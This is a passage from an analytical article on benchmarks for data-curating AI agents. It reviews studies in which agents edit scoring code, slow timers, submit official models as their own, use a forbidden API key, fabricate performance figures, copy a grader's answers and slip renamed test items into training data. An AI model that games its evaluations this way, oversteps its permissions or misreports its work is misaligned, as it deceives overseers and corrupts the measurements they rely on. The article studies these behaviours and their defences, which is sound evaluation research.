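Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark would therefore add about 6.2 points to an agent's total. The best agent in March was Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2%.

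| Benchmark | Base models | Base models, examples in prompt | Opus 4.6 agent | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
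| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Rank and colleagues expect the rise from 7.5% to the 30% range to be relatively easy, because an agent can achieve it by teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers. The table supports this: except on function calling, where the model must produce an exactly specified command for another program, the trained models do about as well as untrained ones given a few examples in the prompt. Function calling contributes 5.5 points to the difference between those two columns, which is 5.1 points in total. On the science questions, the agent raised the models' scores by 17 points, from well below chance to about chance. Agents beat the official models in a few places, such as 89% against 67% for Gemma-3-4B on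 function calling, though the official Gemma also has to handle other tasks.

So 23.2% fairly measures what the agent achieved in ten hours, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent chooses data, because almost any clean set of question-and-answer pairs would teach some of the format, much as a random draw did in Curation-Bench.

Freedom to choose methods also gives an agent ways to break the rules other than the test-set contamination that the judge flagged in some runs. After its repeated attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B produced garbled output, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned version, with the script comment "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". An earlier Claude run had made the same substitution, before Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added the judge. In another run, Claude considered the official model, reread the task, and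 concluded that it had to use the base one. The agent can attempt this swap only because it submits a finished checkpoint, instead of submitting data for the harness to train on.

In the other episode, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B for creative writing and used a teacher model to write training data, which was forbidden. Some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model as a grader, so the workspace contained a key for OpenAI's paid service, with a written instruction to use it only for evaluation. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it could not generate data through the service and switched to public data sets. At around hour seven, after several failed training runs, it ran a script that used the key to have GPT-4o mini write training examples. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text it can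 process at once. That is plausible, since the agent did not mention the rule again, but the log doesn't show whether it happened. Running the grader on a separate service that held the key would have kept the agent from having access to it.

Agents also wrote training examples themselves, which the rules allowed. For the medical benchmark, Opus 4.5 wrote questions about headaches and similar topics, with suitable answers. A more knowledgeable agent can therefore improve its score by putting more knowledge into the data, even if it has no skill at selecting data.

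Scores have risen since March. The ICML 2026 conference abstract by Rank and colleagues gives 27.9% for the best agent, while the figure for the official models is still 51.1%. In November, Gao and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 at 27.2% on the official leaderboard for version 1.1. In their own runs, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%, GLM-5.2 scored 29.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%. These runs are not leaderboard entries because they used a less powerful processor, data sets downloaded in advance, and a set of workflow instructions for every agent. Even so, 36.4% is beyond the range that Rank and colleagues attribute to format.

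Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent for this kind of work. They collected trajectories from stronger agents on other post-training tasks, removed those that had detected cheating or no measurable improvement, and trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the rest. The model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%.

They report results on a shorter version too, PostTrainBench-Lite, with 12 combinations and five hours for each. Its score for a run is

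r = (submitted − base) / (official − base),

cut off at 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 0.63. This score is easier to interpret than a weighted percentage, but it gives no credit for beating the official model and, like the full version, doesn't separate data from method.

### A few settings left to the agent

A benchmark can take over the training code and still leave the agent some say in how training runs. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, put training, serving (running the finished model so that other programs can query it) and evaluation on separate services. The agent submits data and a configuration chosen from permitted settings. It cannot submit training code or replace any of the services. At attempt t,

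(D_t, c_t) = π(Z, H_<t)

M_t = Train(M₀, D_t; c_t)

Here Z is the information the agent starts with, such as the task description and examples of the base model's failures. H_<t is the record of its earlier attempts, and π is the agent's way of turning both into new data D_t and settings c_t. Training always restarts from M₀. The agent sees a selection score for each attempt, and at the end it picks one checkpoint, M_t*, for the official evaluation:

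s = Eval(M_t*)

Δ = s − Eval(M₀)

Because of the c_t in the second line, one agent may get a better result than another through better data or through settings that suit the task better. The permitted settings are not trivial, since an agent in a side experiment varied the learning rate, the number of training steps and the size of the trained part of the model. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their comparison as one of data research through a bounded interface, "rather than data alone under a fully frozen training recipe".

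Four agents tried to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on six benchmarks using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each run had a nominal limit of 16 hours and $500 of training. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base model | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
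| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 53 | 33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |

The three SWE-bench tests consist of software repairs, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. Four of the 24 trained models scored below the untrained one. A different agent won each SWE-bench test.

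In 14 of the 24 settings (58.33%), a later attempt scored higher than the first valid one, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that agents can use feedback. Of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78.26%) ended with a lower-scoring attempt, and the other five only matched their earlier peak.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an agent makes four equally good attempts and the scores differ only by luck, the best one will come after the first attempt three times out of four, so 58% is not by itself evidence of learning. The second figure is partly true by definition, since no attempt can beat the best score of the search. Six of the 24 searches ended at their best level, which is about what one would expect if the order of attempts made no difference, since the median search had between four and five valid attempts.

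Individual runs are better evidence. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Sonnet 5's first eight valid attempts all scored 15% or less, compared with 30% for the base model. The ninth scored 55% and the tenth 56%. A jump of at least 40 points is too big to be luck. Meng and colleagues attribute it to a switch to a different kind of data strategy, but they do not claim to know which part of the switch was responsible.

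The scores are also noisy. Each setting has one main run, most benchmarks have 100 tasks or fewer, and the official evaluation repeats the tasks the agent used to choose its checkpoint. The checkpoint Sonnet 5 chose for GPQA scored 64% during the search and 52% in the official evaluation, with no training in between.

Scores can depend more on where the organisers draw the line between data and training than on which agent is tested. In Curation-Bench, the harness determines which parts of each example the model trains on as part of the frozen recipe, while RSIBench-Data treats this choice as curation and leaves it to the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, examples that trained the model only on the final action of a repair reached a selection score of 39%, compared with 8% for a version that trained on every turn. Other training details also changed between these attempts, so the 31-point difference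 is not all due to this choice.

A fixed service can also affect scores itself. In the side experiment, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve the instruction-tuned Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The untrained model scored 33%, and the agent's attempts scored between 8% and 22%. The 22% came from a control in which the agent trained on one tiny example for one step at a negligible learning rate, which should have left the model almost unchanged. Meng and colleagues suggest that the target was already capable and the agent couldn't find data to improve it, but that doesn't explain why a model with practically no training lost 11 points. On 100 tasks, the drop could be chance, or the trained and untrained versions may have run under slightly different conditions. If the service itself lowers scores, keeping it fixed makes the loss the same for every agent, and no choice of data will recover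 it.

### Who writes the examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDataBench* that RSIBench-Data's checkpoint score does not isolate an agent's ability to write data. This is because the agent submits settings along with the data, and a fixed outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, generates the content of the training examples.

The first reason is sound, and Meng and colleagues had already conceded it. The second is a weaker objection to comparing agents, because they all had the same outside model. It can't favour one agent directly, although an agent that writes good requests will get more out of it. Reliance on that model does limit what the score means, because the agents were planning, commissioning and checking data more than writing it.

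*Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization* (Luo, Ru and colleagues, May 2026) fixes the teacher model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training settings (LoRA, three epochs and one learning rate). The agent writes a program that calls the teacher to produce up to 2,000 examples, with a limit of 12 hours and 50,000 calls. The agent may not write examples directly, which prevents it from supplying its own knowledge that way, as Opus 4.5 did with medical knowledge in PostTrainBench.

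After each submission the agent sees the score on a visible benchmark and some of the student's mistakes. When the run is over, the harness trains the student again on the final data and tests it on a held-out benchmark three times the size. The reported gain is relative:

Gain = (score after − score before) / score before × 100%

Starting with no example questions, GPT-5.2 produced data that raised the student's scores by a relative average of 57.3% across science, code and finance. The student went from 16.7% to 28.6% correct in science, from 21.2% to 31.9% in code, and from 39.9% to 60.1% in finance. When GPT-5.2 had to produce the data in a single pass, without feedback, the average gain was 40.7%.

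Agents working over several rounds mostly outperformed those working in one pass. Luo, Ru and colleagues call this advantage consistent, but when the agents also received 1,000 sample questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average gain fell from 58.0% in one pass to 49.5% over several rounds. Each figure is the mean of only two runs, which can differ a lot. In science, GPT-5.2's two single-pass runs produced students that scored 15.8% and 29.6%. The teacher, the student and the training settings were the same in both runs, so the difference comes mostly from what the agent asked for and what the teacher happened to write. With this much variation, two runs are too few to rank six agents.

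The science experiments also compared the agent's data with data prepared by people. A set sampled from an existing human-curated collection produced a gain of 85%, and a general-purpose pipeline designed by people produced 66%. GPT-5.2 reached 93% with sample questions and 77% without. The agent's figures come from its best submission across all rounds, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

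### Judging the data without training on it

AutoDataBench, from September 2026, removes the training run. Luo, Wang and colleagues point out that companies buy training data item by item, and that a score for a whole batch does not show what each item contributed. They therefore have the agent write a single item, and they judge it before any model trains on it. The item is an executable task made up of an instruction, a working software environment and a verifier, which is a program that checks whether someone has completed the task.

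The agent receives an existing task and transcripts of six attempts at it by a target model, deepseek-v4-pro. It has 45 minutes to write a new task that exposes the same weaknesses. Its score is a product:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the new task has any of eight defects, and otherwise 1. The defects include a verifier that never checks the answer, an answer the solver can find in the supplied files, and a task that copies the original with the names and numbers changed. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and otherwise 0. The reasoning is that a model has nothing to learn from a task it always solves, and that a task it never solves doesn't show what to fix.

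Quality depends on a hidden list of behaviours, which another language model draws up from the transcripts. One entry, for example, is settling a conflict between two documents by comparing their dates, without reading which one replaces the other. If N behaviours are on the list,

quality = min(1, behaviours provoked / ⌈0.6N⌉),

so provoking three out of five earns full marks. In an early trial, every task that provoked the whole list turned out to be a clone of the original.

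The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 out of 1, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.177. The main obstacle was difficulty, as between 75% and 85% of the tasks were too easy or too hard for the target model. Tasks that passed the first two tests usually had high quality scores. When the target model wrote tasks itself, 25% had the right difficulty, the highest share of any author, but more than half of those failed the gate. Staying close to the original task is an easy way to match its difficulty, and the gate is designed to catch this. With 180 minutes instead of 45, Kimi K3 produced more good tasks and its score rose to 0.541, while the cost per usable task barely changed, at $12.62 compared with $11.88.

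Six attempts give a coarse measure of difficulty. A task that the target model solves half the time is close to ideal, but it has a 12.5% chance of scoring zero because the model happens to succeed fewer than one or more than four times out of six. The gate and the quality score depend on the judgement of another language model, Claude Opus 5, which makes errors of its own.

Without a training run, no learning rate or starting checkpoint can distort the score, but there is also no direct evidence that the data would improve a model. The quality term assumes that a task which exposes a weakness will yield training data that fixes it, and Luo, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this. RSIBench-Data gives some reason to doubt it, since its agents also studied the model's failures and wrote data to address them, and several of their models got worse.

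### Good data for which recipe?

A serious objection to freezing the training code is that a data set's quality depends on the model trained on it, the settings and the amount of computation. Let r denote these three together, and F_r(D) the score for data D under r. A closed benchmark compares D₁ with D₂ under one r, but their order may differ under another.

Suppose set A has 2,000 carefully checked solutions and set B has 20,000 of mixed quality. A recipe with 500 weight updates of 16 examples each trains the model on 8,000 examples, which is four passes through A or less than half of B. A may well produce the better model. With 10,000 updates, the model goes through A 80 times or B eight times. By then it has probably learned all it can from A, and the variety in B may matter more. Both results are valid, but a benchmark with the short recipe would teach agents to prefer small, clean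 sets.

Even a minor training setting can favor some agents over others. The recipe in Agentic Data Engineering cuts training examples off at 2,048 tokens, although the student model can handle 8,192 at evaluation. An agent that commissions long, careful solutions will lose their endings, including the final answers. This gives agents that prefer short solutions an advantage that would disappear if the limit were higher. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that larger choices matter too, since their agents' lead over random selection shrank with bigger data budgets and newer starting models.

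The usual reply is to test with more than one model. PostTrainBench uses four, and results collected by Gao and colleagues suggest why this helps. Their fine-tuned agent and GLM-5.2 had nearly the same average, but the fine-tuned agent led by 28.7% to 24.7% when the starting model was Gemma-3-4B and trailed by 27.7% to 31.7% when it was SmolLM3-3B. Testing with only one of those models would have shown a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on the model chosen. Some of that difference may be due to chance.

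Luo, Ru and colleagues also tried other combinations, using GPT-5.2 on the science task. The gains are relative, as before.

| Teacher | Student | One pass | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 51.9% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.4% | 53.2% |

Working over several rounds beat a single pass in every row, which the paper takes as evidence that the findings do not depend on one pair of models. However, the advantage shrank from 35 points to 7.5 with the smaller student. The test also doesn't fully answer the objection, because the agent could make new data for each pair. It indicates that the agent's way of working carries over, but finding out whether the data do would require training one student on the set that was best for the other.

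DataComp-LM addresses the dependence on computation by allowing tests at several scales, so an entrant can see whether a filter that helps a small model still helps a larger one. Agent benchmarks have mostly stayed at one small scale, because the agent needs a new training run for every attempt.

The permitted settings in RSIBench-Data are another answer. They let an agent adjust the recipe to its data, so that a good set does not fail merely because the default learning rate was wrong for it. The benchmark then approximates a different quantity, the best score a data set can reach over a limited list of settings C:

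max F_c(D), for c in C

The weakness is that some agents search the list better than others. The harness could instead train every submission with the same three learning rates and keep the model that scores best on a separate validation set. This would compare data sets more fairly, and no agent could gain from tuning better, but each submission would need three training runs instead of one.

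## Scoring code within the agent's reach

Edits to preprocessing and training mostly raise a score by changing the model, which limits how much they can add. An edit to the scoring code can produce any score. For example, an agent that replaces the scoring function with one that always returns 100 will score 100 with any model, even an untrained one.

Changing one line of a scoring script also takes only seconds, while a round of data curation may take hours of training. The agent can choose how much the edit raises its score. A jump to 100% would make most organisers suspicious, but a five-point gain looks the same on the leaderboard as one from a well-chosen training set.

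### Ways to change a score without changing the model

A typical scorer loads the test questions and answer key, collects the model's replies, compares them with the key, and writes the percentage correct to a results file. An agent with access to the scorer can interfere at any of these steps, so the file could show a score other than 60% for a model that answers 1,200 of 2,000 questions correctly.

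The agent can change the metric, for instance by making the comparison accept every reply, or overwrite the reported result without changing the scorer. It can alter the test split. If a model answers 1,200 of 2,000 questions correctly (60%), deleting 154 of the questions it got wrong leaves 1,846 and raises the score to 65%. If the score depends on speed, the agent can replace the timer with one that runs slow. It can also edit a library (a package of ready-made functions) that the scorer imports.

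| What the agent changes | Example | Does the scoring script itself change? | What the organisers need for a trustworthy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Every reply counts as correct | Yes | The original script |
| Reported result | The agent writes "95%" into the results file | No | A score computed and stored outside the workspace |
| Test split | The agent deletes 154 failed questions | Not if the questions are in a separate file | The original test file |
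| Timer | The clock runs at half speed | Not necessarily | A clock outside the workspace |
| Library | An altered comparison function | No | A clean installation of the software |

Organisers who check only the scoring script for changes can therefore miss four of the five.

Before anyone tested agents of this kind, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) drew a related distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. A reward function takes in observations and returns a number, which the agent learns to maximise. An agent can rewrite the function so that it always returns a high number, or it can feed the function false observations. For example, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on a camera image could cover the lens.

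An agent can tamper with a benchmark's scoring function by editing the metric or an imported library, or with the function's inputs by deleting test questions or slowing the clock. Overwriting the results file is simpler than either, since it replaces the score after the function has returned it. Locking the scoring code is not enough if the agent can still edit the files that the code reads.

Coding agents have also fooled scorers without altering them. *ImpossibleBench* gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests, despite an instruction not to. Others passed the unaltered tests by returning an object programmed to count as equal to anything. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the rigged objects. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly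 by editing tests, and less with OpenAI's models, which used a wider range of methods.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Hiding the scorer would probably hurt a data-curating agent less, since the agent can work from its scores and a description of the answer format.

When the harness trains the model itself, the scorer receives plain text, which can't redefine what counts as equal, so rigged objects are not a danger. They become one again if the agent submits a finished checkpoint and the harness loads program code along with it, because that code runs inside the scoring process.

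### RewardHackingAgents and its four regimes

RewardHackingAgents, which Atinafu and Cohen released in March 2026, measures how well two simple defences protect a score. Each run, or episode, starts with a fresh copy of a workspace containing a training script, an evaluation script, a reference version of the metric, and data split into training, validation and test files. The agent proposes edits, and the harness applies them, runs training and evaluation, and logs which files the scripts open.

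The three tasks are predicting credit risk from tabular data, classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10, and labeling sentences from film reviews in SST-2 as positive or negative. Each task uses a standard type of model for its kind of data. The agents run on either TinyLlama-1.1B or Qwen1.5-7B, both small language models.

Atinafu and Cohen test one form each of tampering and leakage: an edit that makes the evaluation script misreport the model's performance, and a training script that reads the test files or a planted file with the test labels. Four "trust regimes" determine which attacks can work:

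- With everything editable, the agent can rewrite the scorer, and the training script can read the test files.
- With the scoring locked, the harness computes the official score with a pristine copy of the evaluation code from outside the workspace. The training script can still read the test files.
- With the test files denied, any attempt by the training script to read them fails with an error, but the agent can still rewrite the scorer.
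- With both defences, the harness locks the scoring and denies the test files.

The detectors combine three sources of evidence. The harness computes a hash of the evaluation script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the script, so a changed hash is evidence of tampering. It also labels every file access during training as training, validation, test or leaked material, and a logged read of test material is evidence of leakage. Finally, it compares the reported score with a "true" score from the reference code, though a mismatch is inconclusive by itself.

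To measure the worst case, Atinafu and Cohen used a scripted attacker that attempted both tampering and leakage. It ran 120 times for each combination of regime and language model, with 40 runs on each task. Its success rates were the same with both language models, presumably because the script determined the edits.

| Regime | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
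| Everything editable | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring locked | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Test files denied | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A benchmark needs to both lock the scoring code and deny the agent access to the test files. Locking the scorer doesn't prevent leakage, because a scorer that works as intended still marks memorised answers as correct. Denying access to the test files keeps the answers out of training, but an agent that can edit the scorer can still make it print any number. In S = E(T(M₀, P(D))), locking the scorer protects E, while denying access to the test files keeps test information out of E's input, T(M₀, P(D)).

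The zeros for tampering follow from the design. When the scoring is locked, the harness sets the reported score to the trusted one, so the two cannot differ. These runs therefore check that the software works and are not evidence about how agents behave. Atinafu and Cohen give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 3% for attacks against both defences, but this covers only repetitions of the same scripted attacks, and a cleverer attack might succeed every time.

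As a control, Atinafu and Cohen ran an agent that made no edits, and the detectors raised no false alarms in 960 episodes. That was an easy test to pass, because an agent that edits nothing can't change a hash. A harder case would be an agent that edits the evaluation script for an honest reason, such as printing a separate score for each class. Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to that script as a tampering attempt, so their attempt rates could include harmless edits.

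In the control with everything editable, the reported and true scores disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, although nobody had changed the scorer. Atinafu and Cohen label these episodes inconclusive and suggest that wrong labels in the test set or slight differences between copies of the data caused them. But wrong labels should affect both scores equally. And when the harness blocked access to the test files but left the scorer editable, the same control produced no disagreements in 240 episodes. The cause remains unclear, which supports their decision not to treat a mismatch as proof of cheating.

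Using both defences together lengthened the control agent's median episode by about 2%. For agents that made real edits, denying access to the test files added a few per cent, while locking the scorer added 25–31%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger figure to these agents' more frequent evaluations, which trigger more trusted checks. The overhead should be lower in a data-curation benchmark, because its harness has to do the scoring anyway and training takes up most of the time.

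### Tampering in exactly half of the runs

The scripted attacks show what kinds of cheating are possible. To see what agents do when nobody tells them to cheat, Atinafu and Cohen gave two agent designs, labelled "naive" and "instruction", the ordinary goal of improving the metric. Each design ran 40 times on each task, for 240 episodes in each combination of regime and language model and 1,920 in all.

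These agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in 50% of episodes. When they could edit the scorer, tampering also succeeded in 50% of episodes, so nearly every attempt worked, and the reported scores were well above the true ones. The logs recorded no attempts at leakage.

The experiment used two agent designs, so the 50% tampering rate may mean that one design always tampered and the other never did. That would explain why the pooled rate was 50% for both language models and under every regime. If each episode had instead had an independent 50% chance of tampering, a group of 240 episodes would contain exactly 120 cases only about 5% of the time, and its rate would typically differ from 50% by two or three percentage points.

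Rounding could hide misses of that size, so the match alone proves little. But equal tampering rates for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion would be odd if the model determined whether tampering occurred. Differences between tasks can't explain the figure by themselves either, because if both designs always tampered on some of the three tasks and never on the others, the rate would be a third or two-thirds.

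A breakdown by design would settle the question, but the text of the paper gives only the pooled rate. The one-design explanation seems more likely. If it is right, the experiment showed that one of two agent programs edits an exposed scorer, and its 1,920 episodes are closer to two independent observations than to 1,920. That would still be a good reason to lock the scorer, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect another agent to tamper in half of its runs.

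Both language models are also much weaker than those behind the agents in Curation-Bench and PostTrainBench. A stronger model might understand better that it should leave the evaluator alone, or it might find subtler ways to change the score. We can't tell which from this experiment.

Atinafu and Cohen recorded no leakage, but that result doesn't hold generally either. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues' judge caught agents training on test data. Atinafu and Cohen may also have missed some leakage, because their file log doesn't always record reads by a separate program that the training script starts.

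They exclude attacks on the operating system, such as breaking out of the workspace, and leave checks on configuration files and other dependencies for later work. This matters when an agent tampers with a library, because even an unmodified scoring script will import the agent's version if it runs in the agent's environment. The score would then be wrong even though the script's hash is correct.

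### Cases with capable agents

Stronger agents have also tampered with scoring. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported several cases in software development and AI research tasks. In a passage quoted by NIST, the US standards institute, METR observed that models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code", finding existing answers and exploiting other loopholes.

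*ImpossibleBench* recounts that OpenAI's o3 replaced the time function to trick the scoring pipeline on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. An agent can make this kind of replacement in memory while the program runs. The scoring script stays unchanged on disk, so a hash of it would not reveal the replacement.

A participant in a one-week project, published by the course provider BlueDot, later ran o3 on a RE-Bench task about optimising training. A language-model judge found cheating in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it had to train a model and could not copy a reference model made no difference. When told that any cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten. If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would arise only about once in 300 such experiments, so the warning probably reduced the cheating, though it did not eliminate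 it. The cheating seems to have included copying the reference model, which exploits a scorer without editing it.

In an early version of PostTrainBench with simpler instructions, the Codex agent modified the code of Inspect AI, a software framework for running evaluations, to inflate its scores. Rank and colleagues responded by adding stricter instructions and a judge. These may discourage such an edit or catch it afterwards, but the agent can still make it. Scoring every submitted checkpoint with a clean installation of Inspect would make the edit useless.

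Read access to the scoring code can be enough for an agent to produce a false result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to build a five-step machine-learning pipeline, from preprocessing to evaluation. The agent, running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the script that checked submissions and worked out that it never loaded the model. The agent then wrote plausible performance figures into the report and saved an empty file in place of the model. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The submission passed all the automated checks, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

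Another of Thaman's tasks asked for the identifiers of certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. The honest solution took about eight commands. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader, and copied them in two commands. The answers were correct, so the score alone did not reveal the copying. When Thaman removed the grader's folder from the environment, the same agent solved the task honestly.

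### How often it happens

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that could be solved honestly or through a shortcut. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. The share of cases in which a model used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The share was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards. This comparison suggests that post-training matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two models differ in their whole post-training.

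These rates come from fairly small samples. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven linked tasks, or 180 tasks if each link counts once. The two DeepSeek percentages match 25 and 1 out of 180. If 180 is the right total, a model with no recorded exploits could still have a true rate of one or two per cent. Thaman also found that models with near-zero rates on the standard tasks cheated more on harder ones.

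Better-protected environments lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

Newer models vary even more in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

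| Study | Agents | Reported rate | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atinafu and Cohen | Two designs on two small models | 50% | Editing the evaluator |
| *ImpossibleBench*, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% or 76%, depending on how the tests were altered | Passing a test that contradicts the specification |
| Thaman | 13 models | 0% to 13.9% | Any of six kinds of exploit |
| Gray Swan | 20 models | 0.8% to 62.8% | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a goal, or crossing a boundary |

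Both studies count more than tampering, so the two ranges at the bottom of the table are not a sign that agents became more dishonest during 2026. Thaman's other categories are reading leaked answers, skipping required steps, exploiting the way the grader reads an answer, tailoring work to the visible checks, and disrupting the evaluation. The DeepSeek agent's invented performance figures count as skipping steps, although they also plainly falsify the reported result. In one of Gray Swan's examples, which has little to do with scoring, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

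Studies also differ in how they find cheating. Thaman applies fixed rules to the logs. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, 94% of the labels were right, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to check the trajectories for prohibited or out-of-scope actions. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

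Cheating is the only way to pass in *ImpossibleBench*, so high rates there don't show how often GPT-5 would cheat when an honest solution exists. The rate also depends on the instructions. On a set of shorter programming problems from the same benchmark, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions, but in only 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report any flawed test.

Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the shared record contained any submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Organisers who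 give a data-curating agent logs of earlier attempts should therefore remove any that include tampering, not just mark them as invalid.

None of these studies measures how often a data-curating agent would edit a scorer within its reach. Even the lowest positive rate among them would be a problem for a leaderboard, because leaderboards reward the highest score. Suppose that agents tamper in 0.8% of runs and that a run with tampering gets the top score. In 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one such case is

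1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%,

and that run would then take first place.

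## Test items in the training data

Even when the organisers lock the pipeline and block access to the test files, the agent writes the training set and can add test questions it finds elsewhere. Most tests in use are public, so an agent with internet access can download them, and an agent without it may find test questions in the candidate pool. A popular test may also have appeared so often in the training data of the agent's language model that the model can reproduce the questions.

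### What the PostTrainBench judge found

The agents in PostTrainBench understood that they must not train on test items. Rank and colleagues quote notes such as "avoiding test contamination", and most runs used other public data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter for HumanEval, the programming test, that discarded any training example defining a function with one of more than 70 names from the test.

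When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, their judge, which runs on GPT-5.1 Codex, raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Twelve of the flags came from the 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest overall score.

The simplest method was to load the test itself. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA and repeated them ten times, with the comment "Repeat the data multiple times to overfit to GPQA". Other agents wrote test questions into their data-preparation scripts and presented them as synthetic examples. In one script, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the function names but kept the logic, descriptions and test cases the same. The renaming would have evaded the Opus 4.5 filter, which matched each name only when a bracket immediately followed it.

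Agents also built data from the test without copying its questions. Opus 4.6 went through the model's failures, sample number by sample number, on BFCL, the function-calling test, and generated training examples for the same failure patterns. Kimi K2.5 read the medical benchmark's files, extracted its themes and marking criteria, and wrote examples to match them. In another case, Opus 4.6 trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public data set that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

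An agent can make that last mistake while trying to follow the rules, and the same is true of an earlier problem with BFCL. Its Hugging Face page offers a split called "train" that contains the evaluation questions. In the ten-hour runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on these questions. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they also write that the agent often failed to recognise what the split contained. It seems more likely that the agent misunderstood the split than that it cheated deliberately.

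The flag counts are weak evidence for the link Rank and colleagues see between capability and rule-breaking. They see a link because the best agent had the most flags, but Opus 4.6 ran every task three times, while Kimi K2.5 apparently ran each task once, for a total of 28 runs. Kimi K2.5 cheated on four different benchmarks, so its rate was probably close to Opus 4.6's 14%, although its overall score was less than half as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags.

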